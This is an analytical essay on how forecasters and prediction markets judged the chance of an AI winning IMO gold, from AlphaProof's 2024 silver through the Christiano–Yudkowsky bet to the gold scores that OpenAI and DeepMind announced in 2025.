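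### The run under the terms of the bet

A 29th point from partial credit would not have won Yudkowsky the bet. If AlphaProof had instead solved Problem 5 as well, after another few days, the total would have been 35 points.

Most of that run would have met the conditions Christiano spelled out in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* in 2025. People may translate the problems into a formal language if the translation wouldn't meaningfully help a human contestant, but the AI must find the answers itself. Its makers must have the computers in place and choose the software and settings before they see the problems. DeepMind had fixed the settings beforehand, and AlphaProof's training on variants of each problem ran automatically. People might have argued over the translation of Problem 5, since the translator has to decide how to represent a strategy.

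The run would have exceeded the bet's time limit. When a lab reports how long its system took only on the problems it solved, as labs often do, Christiano assumes that the system divides each day's four and a half hours equally among the problems it has not yet solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds, which leaves two and a quarter hours each for Problems 5 and 6. A 60-hour run on Problem 6 is about 27 times too long. On the first day each problem gets 90 minutes, and AlphaProof took at least two days on each of the two it solved. Only Problem 4 would have counted, so the official score for the bet would have been 7.

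Floris van Doorn, the mathematician who had puzzled over AlphaProof's odd proofs, faced the same question in his own Manifold market, *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?*. Around the end of 2024 he proposed to resolve that year as "no", and the market later resolved that way, so the run that had raised the probability of gold to 69% did not count as a bronze there. He accepted that a computer cluster's running time is somewhat arbitrary and that a bigger cluster might have finished in nine hours. But he was sure that DeepMind had already used a lot of computing and would have loved to announce a result within the time limit. He also noticed that its employees spoke of "silver-level performance" and avoided saying that they would have won a medal.

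Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and the 2024 result would not have met that condition even without a time limit. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, but Christiano's rule made Problem 3, on combinatorics, the hardest of 2024. That ranking matched his intent. Problem 6 was a functional equation, and in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* he had considered a version of the rule that explicitly ranked functional equations lower, because some are very easy for machines.

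### Whether a silver should change anything

Christiano had written in 2022 that a bronze or silver would lead him to none of the conclusions that he would draw from a gold. On the day of the announcement, a LessWrong reader argued that people should now move part of the way towards those conclusions, if the news held up and they had not already done so. The reader also guessed that Yudkowsky could expect to win over half a bit of credit. The exact figure, at a price of 69%, is

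0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 = 0.65 bits,

since a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit and a failure would cost him about an eighth of a bit.

The case for a partial update follows from Christiano's own numbers. He said that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. If he gave gold an 8% chance and 25% was his average over both outcomes, his probability without a gold must have been about 23.7%, because

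0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%.

If the chance of gold rises to 69%, the average becomes

0.69 × 40% + 0.31 × 23.7% = 35%.

The same calculation raises his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 43%. It assumes that a silver matters only because it makes a gold more likely. Anyone who accepts that assumption and raises the probability of gold has to raise the other two probabilities as well.

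The reader was asking what to believe in July 2024, with one contest still to go, and had the better argument on that question. Christiano's statement makes sense as a rule for settling the bet after all four contests. If the best result by then was a silver, Yudkowsky would have predicted nothing that Christiano had not, and would deserve no credit.

How far to change the probability of transformative AI by 2040 depends on the new probability of gold, which may differ from the market's. Someone who now gave gold a 30% chance would raise the probability of transformative AI only from 25% to 29%. Christiano found the 2024 results close to what he had expected of machines, but he also wrote in 2025 that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had learned something from that progress, even though the bet gave Yudkowsky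 no points for it.

### AlphaZero as a guide to the next year

The most confident forecasts came from people who saw AlphaProof as AlphaZero applied to mathematics. The bettor behind *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* wrote after the announcement that they would very likely win. They saw the silver as the expected result of combining language models with the kind of self-play that had worked in Go. Their bet may also have been easier to win than the Manifold one. The discussion of the $500 bet's terms mentions a system trained for the 2026 Olympiad, which would allow one more contest.

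DeepMind's researchers spoke in similar terms. Roberts (2024), in the New York Times article *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof*, quotes David Silver saying that such an algorithm can "keep learning" until it solves the hardest problems that humans can solve, and perhaps go beyond them. Silver considered speed secondary, "really just a matter of how much compute power" one is prepared to use. Thomas Hubert recalled that AlphaZero had rediscovered all the knowledge of chess in less than a day and of Go in about a week. Pushmeet Kohli said "We want to be perfect" about the two unsolved problems.

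None of them gave a date for gold in the article or in DeepMind's announcement. Their remarks show that the company meant to continue, which eased the worry that it might not try again. Silver's two claims are incomplete as a forecast for 2025. A method that can learn indefinitely may still learn too slowly to win gold in a year, and more computing power speeds up only the parts of the work that can run in parallel. Van Doorn's point applies here too, since DeepMind had strong reason to buy enough computing power to meet the time limit if it could. Gowers also expected the times to fall, but through gains in efficiency.

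The comparison with Go has another weakness, which a LessWrong commenter explained. Every game of Go begins on an empty board, so a program that plays against itself keeps reaching positions worth learning. If it trained on boards with stones scattered at random, it would become a much worse player. Mathematics has no equivalent starting point, and most statements a computer could generate at random are not worth proving. AlphaProof avoided this by starting from a million problems written by people. It could make variants of them, but what it learned still depended on which problems people supplied and how well they translated into Lean.

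Jason Rute drew a more modest lesson in the thread Wieser opened. He was struck that AlphaProof combined standard parts (automatic translation, search and reinforcement learning). He concluded that a massive team with massive computing power could go a long way with them, and he hoped the result would inspire new ideas as well as a desire for more computers. His view somewhat supports a forecast of gold, because a company can add people and machines within a year more reliably than it can make a discovery. Christiano had said he would conclude something similar from a gold, that engineering effort matters more to the pace of AI than slow, smooth growth in scale.

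### Brute force and the combinatorics problems

A LessWrong commenter thought that people were overestimating the result. The commenter argued that AlphaProof used methods similar to those of decades ago with far more computing power, and that olympiad problems suited it because contestants reuse a limited stock of techniques. The commenter offered to "bet a lot" that the system would fail on almost any combinatorics problem, but named no stake or date.

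Another reader replied with a statement by Po-Shen Loh, who had coached the US Olympiad team for ten years. Loh said that when the national coaches choose the problems, they search old and obscure competitions for anything similar to a proposed problem, and drop it if they find a similar one. Students who have learned to copy worked examples therefore often get stuck on their first Olympiad problems. Loh thought that AlphaProof's success "strikes at the heart of discovery". The sceptic answered that the problems might be new but the methods were not.

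Both can be right. The coaches remove problems that resemble earlier ones, which makes memorization less useful. They don't remove problems that can be solved by a long search, since no student could carry one out in the time allowed. The coaches did not remove Problem 6 of 2024, and AlphaProof still solved it mostly by substitution and splitting into cases.

Traders raised the same doubt about combinatorics on a stricter market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest. One highly doubted that a system at AlphaProof's level could solve the combinatorics problems, no matter how many versions its makers tried. Another pointed out that AlphaProof already tried large numbers of proof strategies, so running more copies would add little. These were good reasons to expect the system to miss the hard combinatorics problems again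 unless it was improved.

They were weaker reasons to expect no gold, because Christiano's estimate implied that even an unimproved system had a 10% to 20% chance of getting an exam that suited it, ignoring the time limit.

The optimists, however, were forecasting rapid progress over the next year, which the score of 28 alone could not justify. Suppose that the unimproved system would win gold on 20% of papers. To reach the price of 69%, improvements or a different system would have to win gold on about 61% of the remaining papers, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.69. The work would also have to fit within four and a half hours a day.

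### Research mathematics and general intelligence

Kevin Buzzard congratulated the team, then answered "Research math: No" to the question of whether the techniques were ready for research. He called the Olympiad child's play by comparison. Its problems take hours and need only a small, well-defined list of techniques, without calculus or group theory, whereas a human advance in research can take months or years.

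Gowers told Roberts that computers still seemed to have "quite a long way to go" before they could do research-level mathematics. But he thought it a fairly safe bet that if DeepMind could solve at least some hard Olympiad problems, a useful research tool could not be far off. Buzzard suggested that their views might differ because of their fields. Gowers had recently helped prove a conjecture that was easy to state in Lean, while in Buzzard's part of number theory even the statements of interesting theorems were well beyond Lean at the time.

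Kim Morrison, the Lean developer, thought that research uses were much closer than Buzzard suggested. Mathematicians working on a large problem often spend a long time finding out whether a smaller statement that would help is true. Morrison argued that a machine that could sometimes prove such a statement would be useful even if nobody could understand the proof. Another user objected that this depends on who pays for the computing, because the proof could come too late to help.

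This disagreement has little bearing on gold in 2025. Buzzard's reasons for doubting that AlphaProof could do research are also reasons to expect it to do well at the Olympiad, where a short list of techniques is enough. In the same discussion, he asked what the next challenge should be if one regarded the Olympiad as a game that would be solved "by this time next year". He evidently did not find the idea absurd, though he was not making a formal forecast.

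Other readers argued about what the silver implied for general intelligence. One LessWrong commenter recalled that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought that solving Olympiad problems might require a fully general AI. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, had compared training on formal proofs to training on board games. The commenter concluded that AlphaProof supported Sanderson's comparison, because it was a narrow system much like AlphaGo. Another reader, a former olympiad contestant, added that algebra and geometry have more standard techniques than combinatorics, which would help explain why a narrow system had done well in them.

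I.M.O. gold thus became more probable but less informative about general AI. Someone who had expected gold only in the far future because it seemed to require general intelligence now had to expect it sooner, without necessarily expecting general intelligence any sooner. Christiano's planned move from 25% to 40% would then be too large if a system like AlphaProof won gold, but more appropriate if a general language model did.

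### The natural-language experiment

Google DeepMind had also tried a natural-language system based on Gemini on the 2024 problems. The company said in one short paragraph near the end of its announcement that the results "showed great promise" and that the system could be combined with other AI systems.

The acknowledgements credit about twenty people for the language system alone. Eleven more, including Evan Chen, helped evaluate its output, which a Lean kernel could not check. Thang Luong led work on both this system and AlphaGeometry 2. Roberts reports that Luong and Quoc Le ran a team of some 20 researchers in California, about as large as Hubert's in London, and that Luong had recruited a dozen IMO medallists for it.

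Roberts also describes an "informal" system that was creative but sometimes made things up, though less often than language models usually do. The article could confuse readers by presenting this system as one of the approaches behind the silver. AlphaProof did use a language model to guess answers, and a different group at DeepMind had developed that part. But the experimental system that wrote whole solutions in words contributed nothing to the 28 points.

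Forecasters seem to have given the experiment almost no weight. The arguments on LessWrong, Manifold and the Lean forum were about AlphaProof's search, the three days it took and its failure at combinatorics. A few people suggested that natural language might help with the unsolved problems, but as a supplement to Lean. In the autumn, one Manifold trader still expected that the AI to win gold "won't be just an LLM" (a large language model), though it might contain one. The 38 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* put the chance of a gold before October 2024 at 10%. The question resolved as "no", but its short deadline and public availability requirement made it a poor guide to what DeepMind might do privately by the following summer.

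"Great promise" was weak evidence of what the language system could already do, because a company that publishes an exact score for one system and only praise for another probably has a lower score for the second. The large team working on the language system was stronger evidence for forecasts of gold, because it gave DeepMind a second way to get there that did not depend on Lean. If a forecaster gave AlphaProof's successor a 50% chance and the language system an independent 20%, the chance that at least one would succeed was 60% (1 − 0.5 × 0.8).

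Even a forecast of 20% might have looked too high in July 2024. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced DeepMind's gold, which a language model had won, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

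## How the forecasts rose and fell before the 2025 contest

### From o1 to the winter peak

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and spends more time on harder questions. One trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market about the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, concluded that a model could do well in contests without special mathematical training if it had more time for the hard problems. Few others seem to have bought on the news, since the price stayed near 70% and the market's list of news items shows no jump for o1. Manifold's stricter market, which covered only the 2025 contest, was at 65% about a week later.

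The forecasts rose in the winter, after OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, in December. Early in January a trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* called "the jump to 85%" a crazy change of mood from a year before. The table shows prices from saved copies of the two markets and from traders' comments. Dates marked "about" are estimates.

| Date | Market on the bet | 2025-only market | Recent news |
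|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2024 | about 70% | 65% | o1 |
| about early January 2025 | 85% | – | o3 |
| 9 January | 83% | 80% | – |
| about 19 January | 79% | 80% | – |
| 31 January | – | 77% | – |
| about early February | up to 91% | – | AlphaGeometry 2 paper |
| about April | 82% | 69% | US olympiad test |
| 24 May | – | 51% | Deep Think |
| 1 July | – | 44% | – |
| 9 July | – | 38% | – |
| 12 July | 45% | – | – |
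| about 18 July | 26% | – | released models' results |

The February figure comes from small orders to buy at 91% or less, so the true price may have been lower. The last figure comes from a commenter who wrote after the contest that the odds of gold had dropped from 50% to about 26% within a week. The commenter probably meant the market on the bet, because the stricter market was already at 38%.

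On 9 January, Manifold traders gave 89% to a bronze or better by the end of the year and 35% to first place, according to prices shown on the page of a related question about whether the market on the bet would pay out before the contest. Half a year after AlphaProof's silver, they gave only 54% to the first gold coming from formal methods. Applying this split to the 83% for gold gives about 45 percentage points to formal systems and 38 to other systems, mainly language models that write proofs in words.

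These figures are rough. Traders gave a 62% chance that the first AI to win gold would integrate Lean, which can hardly be more likely than its using formal methods at all. They also gave an 80% chance of gold if an AI won at least a bronze. Multiplying that by the 89% they gave for at least a bronze implies a 71% chance of gold, well below the 83% they gave for gold directly.

Some traders hoped to settle the bet early. One wanted o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, tested on the 2024 problems, and argued that a gold there should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had not been trained on them. Another, who had just bet 10,000 units of play money on "no", replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it was attempting. Christiano said that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

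### Why the same gold had different prices

By April, forecasts of the chance of an AI winning gold in 2025 ranged from 30% to 82% across sources, which worded their questions differently.

| Question | Which systems count | Deadline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | any, within students' time limits | end of 2025 | 82% (about April) |
| Manifold, 2025 contest only | any, within students' time limits | 20 August 2025 | 69% (about April) |
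| Kalshi | those that two prize bodies confirm | end of 2025 | 30% (about April) |
| Manifold, published before the contest | public or described in detail beforehand | shortly after the contest | 12% (9 July) |

Both of the larger Manifold markets accepted closed systems and had the same time limit, so their forecasts differed mostly because of their deadlines and judges. The 2025-only market required reliable publications to report the gold within a month, before a model was likely to have trained on the solutions. The other market stayed open until December and paid out if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success.

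A trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* warned that solutions appear online the day after the exam, so models released in December would have trained on them. A company might then announce a gold and say it had filtered the solutions out. The trader was less than 20% sure that both men would reject such a claim. Others pointed to the words "made before the IMO", but the trader replied that language models are trained in many stages, and their makers can choose which one to call the finish.

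If every gold that counted in the 2025-only market also counted for the bet, the April prices imply a 42% chance of a late or disputed gold after a failure in July (0.69 + 0.31 × 0.42 = 0.82). A chance that high is hard to justify after Christiano's statement in January. By the second week of July, the same calculation gives only 11%.

The real-money exchanges had a different problem, because their resolution sources might be unable to confirm a gold medal. Polymarket's question, which Struct reproduces, is whether any AI wins gold by 31 December 2025, and its resolution sources are the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relies on the "IMO Grand Challenge Committee" and XTX Markets, which funds the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge existed only as draft rules and the AIMO Prize requires public sharing, so a company could win gold with a closed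 model and leave both bodies with nothing to confirm.

A trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were about an open-source AI. If both groups of traders agreed about the chance of a gold, these prices imply a 43% chance (30/70) that a gold would satisfy the prize bodies. The low real-money price was therefore poor evidence that people with money at stake thought a gold was less likely.

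Openness requirements had a similar effect on other questions. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, on which only nine people had traded, was at 12% on 9 July, when the 2025-only market was at 38%. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was more lenient about access, requiring only that some people outside the lab had been able to run the model. An internal system such as AlphaProof would still not count.

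Forecasters on Metaculus changed their minds less over the winter. In December 2024, the median forecast of the 15 people answering *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. Metaculus' median for an open-source AI was 2026 in both October 2024 and March 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes earlier median forecasts, probably from the same site: 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Most of the movement since 2021 thus came long before AlphaProof's silver.

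### The test on the US olympiad

On 19 and 20 March 2025, American students sat the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO and comparable difficulty. Within hours of the problems' release, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave all six to language models and asked for complete proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Four judges with experience of national olympiad teams or their selection marked the proofs out of seven, with two judges for each problem.

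The six models in the first round averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42, all under 5%. Many of these models did very well in contests that ask only for a number. Their training had rewarded correct final answers, which a computer can check easily, and had taught them little about proof.

One USAMO problem asks for which positive integers k the sum of the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle is always divisible by n + 1. The row 1, 2, 1 (n = 2) rules out k = 1, since its sum, 4, is not divisible by 3. For k = 2 the sum is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, which is divisible by 3. A model called QwQ derived that every even k has the property, but gave only 2 as its answer because its reasoning treated the required answer as a single boxed integer.

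Other models treated a pattern from a few small cases as proved, or labeled a crucial step trivial. Their answers also almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas students usually know when they have failed.

The models were no better at marking. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a correct solution, it awarded its own proofs an average of 19.5 points instead of 0.9. This was a serious obstacle to training a natural-language system as DeepMind had trained AlphaProof, because a marker like o3-mini would have rewarded thousands of false proofs, whereas Lean rejects them all. A later model, o4-mini, marked more accurately but favoured answers from OpenAI's own models.

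By 2 April the team had added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 10.3 points, or about 25%. It earned 10 of those on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. A trader on Manifold suspected it had been trained on the problems. But Petrov and colleagues count it among the models available before the problems became public, and two weeks would have left little time to train on them anyway.

Traders disagreed about how much the test mattered. Several replied that language models had never been the most likely route to gold, and that systems like AlphaProof avoid reasoning errors by writing formal proofs. This limits how far the price should have moved. If the test had halved the 38 points that January's prices gave to systems without formal methods, the total would have dropped from 83% to 64%. The 2025-only market fell less, from 77% at the end of January to 69% in April.

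### Deep Think and the summer slide

In May, Google announced Deep Think, which Google's *Gemini 2.5* describes as a reasoning mode in which the model considers multiple hypotheses before responding. Deep Think scored 49.4% on the 2025 USAMO, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025), which is close to three full solutions out of six. It solved the two easy problems and Problem 2, which Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a MOHS rating of 30M. The highest known score on this exam had risen from under 5% to nearly 50% in about two months.

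The forecast probability of a gold medal did not recover. The 2025-only market was at 51% on 24 May, a few days after the announcement, and at 44% on 1 July. Manifold shows 38% for 9 July.

The slide from 77% to 38% meant that traders treated what they had learned, including the absence of good news, as about five and a half times as probable if there would be no gold as if there would be one. Prices often slide as a deadline approaches, as with Admiral Poindexter's resignation, because each uneventful day leaves less time for the event to happen. That does not explain this slide, because an AI could win gold at the 2025 contest only in July, so none of its chances had passed by June.

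Forecasters had some reason to doubt that AI would win gold. In January they had hoped for strong results on old Olympiad papers within a week, but instead they saw poor results on the USAMO test. AlphaProof might also need days for each problem, as in 2024. In June a trader on Manifold interpreted an interview remark by the mathematician Terence Tao to mean that AI could not meet the time limit, and suspected that Tao had inside information.

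A weaker argument was that the problems might be chosen to be hard for AI. One trader guessed that people who proposed problems would try them on a language model first and change them until it failed. Others replied that the Jury picks problems to test students and has no reason to think about AI. Another trader disagreed, because a problem that a language model can solve is probably too similar to earlier ones. But the organizers could test only released models, so they had little way to rule out problems that a company's stronger private system could solve.

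### Christiano's rules for July

The market on the bet was at 45% on 12 July. By then Christiano had said in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. He also set conditions on translation and time, which had both been at issue in AlphaProof's 2024 run, and rules for repeated attempts, grading and delays.

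An AI that wrote in ordinary language could produce many candidate proofs but had to choose one for marking. A company could not make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and report only the one that won gold, because a system with a 10% chance of gold on each independent run would almost certainly win at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 99.997%). The company could, however, divide its computers between a hundred approaches within the time limit and let an automatic rule pick the most promising. Attempts by different companies counted separately, so gold became more likely as more labs entered.

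The rule on candidate proofs favours formal systems because a language model has to judge its own work, and the USAMO test had shown that language models do this poorly.

Christiano planned to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If a company did not disclose its running time and could not clarify it, he would assume that a system that seemed to benefit from very heavy computing had exceeded the limit. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would trust that it had not adjusted the system after a failure, but he would be more suspicious after a longer delay.

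Christiano also addressed the old disagreement about the deadline. He would have raised his 8% to about 10% if the AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until December. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, Christiano would not love it but would not find it crazy, and he would conclude that they had been forecasting different events.

### Burnham's forecast

Shortly before the contest, Greg Burnham wrote in an article for Epoch AI that AlphaProof, together with AlphaGeometry 2, had a 70% chance of gold and a 5% chance of an impressively creative solution. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems, which would mean a bronze or silver. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would either solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution to any problem.

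Burnham did not state a language model's chance of gold, but these figures also limit it. When gold requires five solutions, at least one must be to Problem 3 or 6, so the chance is at most 5%. If four solutions are enough in three years out of ten, and every model that solved three problems also solved a fourth, the chance would still be at most 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 23%.

Burnham's 70% for AlphaProof and the market's 38% measure different things. Burnham did not find the time limit very relevant, because engineers can usually make a working system faster afterwards. His figure also referred to Google's best system, whether or not Google published the results. Leaving language models aside, the two forecasts agree if there was about a 54% chance that a gold-level AlphaProof would finish in time and that Google would announce the result (0.70 × 0.54 = 0.38).

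Burnham expected to learn little from a gold. Almost all of his 70% probability of gold came from exams with at most one hard combinatorics problem, where AlphaProof could grind out five or six solutions as it had for Problem 6 in 2024. Any remaining geometry would go to a specialised system, whose success would be weak evidence about AI in general. If every creative performance also earned gold, a gold for AlphaProof would have raised his probability of creativity only from 5% to about 7% (5/70).

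A gold or silver for a language model would show that such models had become better at writing proofs. Burnham thought this would help mathematicians but might not matter much beyond that. He wanted evidence of creative problem-solving, which medals do not measure, because it would suggest that AI can go beyond what it learned in training.

He therefore proposed comparing the machines' proofs with the organizers' own solutions, which are meant to cover every approach. The 2024 guide has seven solutions to Problem 6, and none resembles AlphaProof's. He also planned to check whether a language model had relied on obscure knowledge. On one USAMO problem, models had recognized a connection to Gabriel graphs, a topic the organizers probably did not expect any student to know. The connection did not help the models enough to solve the problem.

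### DeepMind's silence

Burnham was surprised by how little DeepMind had said about AlphaProof since the silver. The company could have demonstrated it on the USAMO or on the Putnam, the leading American contest for university students. He suggested that DeepMind might have stopped investing in it, or found further progress too expensive or infeasible.

DeepMind's silence was evidence against gold only to the extent that DeepMind was less likely to stay silent if the project was succeeding. Suppose DeepMind had a 60% chance of saying nothing if AlphaProof was on course for gold and a 90% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 2/3, which lowers a forecast of 70% to 61%. Even that drop may be too large, because DeepMind had not told the public about AlphaProof before the silver either.

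It was even weaker evidence about language models. Google had published Deep Think's USAMO score in May, so it was clearly still working on olympiad mathematics. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the decisive techniques were so recent that the result surprised many of the company's own researchers. OpenAI therefore had nothing to announce in the spring.

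Brown also says that about two months before OpenAI's announcement, the IMO invited the company to a formal version of the contest, in Lean, and OpenAI declined. The invitation would have reassured traders who feared that no company would try, but it was not public.

### The last week

The students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project of the same name that tests language models on new contests before they can train on the problems. Within days, the project had results for models released before the exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with about 31%, or 13 points, well short of a bronze. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, got 11.9%.

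MathArena had given the models considerable help. For each of its four attempts at a problem, a model wrote 32 solutions and compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human judges. In the best of its four attempts, Gemini solved Problem 3, and it earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. No released model solved Problem 1, a combinatorics problem that most people would consider the easiest on the paper. MathArena's team thought the gaps in the solutions to Problems 4 and 5 were relatively minor and that models might soon close them.

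The scores gave little reason to change a forecast of gold, though some people took them as proof of how weak AI still was. Gemini had scored about 25% on the USAMO in the spring, so 31% on a similar exam was roughly what traders should have expected. The forecast depended on how much better the unreleased models were.

The score depended on the procedure as well as the model. On 21 July, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the same released model could solve five of the six problems with a more elaborate procedure. A Manifold user objected that Huang and Yang had given the model hints, and the solutions were public by then, so the result is weaker evidence of what a forecaster could have expected before the exam.

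The companies were silent again, but this time their silence was almost no evidence about their results. According to an account in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the companies cooperating with the IMO agreed on 16 July to withhold their results until 28 July or later, so as not to distract from the students. Traders may not have known about the agreement, but they could have remembered that DeepMind announced its 2024 silver more than a week after the exam.

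Traders sold anyway, and the fall from 45% to 26% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.43. If the silence alone caused the fall, traders acted as if a gold would already have become public 57% of the time. The price had risen from about 19% just before the news of the silver to 69% just after it, but most of that rise was gone on the eve of OpenAI's announcement on 19 July.

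## The 2025 gold measured against the forecasts

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO, the gold threshold. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored nothing on Problem 6. Of the 72 students who won gold, 46 also scored 35, the most common score in the contest. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) pointed out that five students had full marks and neither AI did.

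### Who marked the proofs

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, according to which the company's model worked under the same rules as the students. The model read the official problem statements, had two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in words. OpenAI arranged the marking itself. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score.

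Luong and Lockhart report that IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they use for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. But he said the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind AI results, including how much computing was used and whether humans helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

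One coordinator doubted even the marking. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and from coordinators' discussions with team leaders and each other. Joseph Myers, who marked AlphaProof's proofs in 2024, had written in June that a fair comparison with students would need the same marking schemes.

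These objections would matter more if the proofs had gaps, because a marking scheme mainly determines how much an incomplete solution is worth. Both companies published their solutions. A reader who replied to the coordinator had checked both companies' solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to get full marks, although a long part of OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 repeated itself without making progress.

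Two other companies entered systems that work in Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover officially scored 30 points, a silver, after three days of work. ByteDance Seed (2025) lists full marks for Problems 2 to 5 and two points for Problem 1, where the system had found the right construction but no proof. One point of such partial credit would have given DeepMind a gold score in 2024. Seed-Prover completed Problem 1 after four more days. The AI company Harmonic announced on 28 July that its system, Aristotle, had solved the first five problems.

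| System | Result | Time | Problem statements | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 35 points | within the students' sessions | official text | same model |
| Gemini Deep Think | 35 points | within the students' sessions | official text | same model |
| Aristotle | five full solutions | – | translated by hand | separate engine |
| Seed-Prover | 30 points, later five full solutions | three days, then four more | translated by hand | separate engine |

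### Five moderate problems and a very hard one

Four teams with different methods failed on the same problem, which suggests that the exam strongly influenced the result. Epoch AI lists Evan Chen's MOHS difficulty ratings for the six problems as 5M, 20M, 25M, 15M, 15M and 50M. Since 2000, only one other paper has had five problems rated 25M or lower, and only two other problems have received a 50M. More than 15% of the students solved Problem 3, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years.

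Problem 1, the easiest for students, was awkward for every machine. In the problem, a line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. Exactly n lines must cover all points (a, b) with positive whole coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, and contestants have to find how many of those lines can be sunny.

The points form a triangle with n points along each side. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, counts the 3(n − 1) points on its edges. A line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. For n ≥ 4 this is too few, so at least one line must run along a side. That line is not sunny, and removing it and its points leaves a triangle with n − 1 points along each side and n − 1 lines to cover it. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, where checking the six points by hand gives 0, 1 or 3 sunny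 lines.

A person can see at a glance that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, found that both language models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this, which he attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. Aristotle's proof used derangements, rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place, instead of the fact that a line crosses the edge of a triangle at most twice, which is obvious in a picture but cumbersome in Lean. Seed-Prover's proof was 4,000 lines long.

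Problem 3 looked harder but suited machines better. It concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides

bᵃ − f(b)^f(a).

Setting both a and b to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ, since it already divides the second term. Substituting prime numbers then gives almost everything else. Burnham called this doing the obvious thing, and both language models took the same path as people.

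Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered requires 4,048 tiles, because every row needs one tile on each side of the gap, except the first and last, which need only one each. A small grid shows that this is wasteful. On a 4 × 4 grid the diagonal method takes six tiles, but five are enough (each letter is a tile and each dot an uncovered square):

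```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

For the full grid the answer is 2,112, or 2025 + 2 · 45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2025. Finding this number is hard, and proving that no arrangement does better is harder. No AI received even partial credit, so Burnham inferred that none had found the number.

### What became of the four caveats

AlphaProof had taken two to three days on each problem it solved. The two language models finished within the time limit, but the limit doesn't restrict how much computation they use. Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them, and a company can run as many chips as it likes during the four and a half hours. The terms of the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet allowed unlimited hardware.

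The Lean systems were still too slow to meet the competition's time limit. Seed-Prover needed three days each for Problems 3 and 4 and up to a day for Problem 5. Under Christiano's rule for dividing up the time, only Problem 2, the geometry problem, would certainly have counted. In December, a new version proved the same five problems in 16.5 hours, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Releases Math Reasoning Model Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), which is still longer than the nine hours students get over two sessions. The total time had nonetheless fallen from seven days to less than one in five months, roughly a tenfold speedup if the hardware was similar. AlphaProof would have needed a thirteenfold speedup in a year to meet the time limit.

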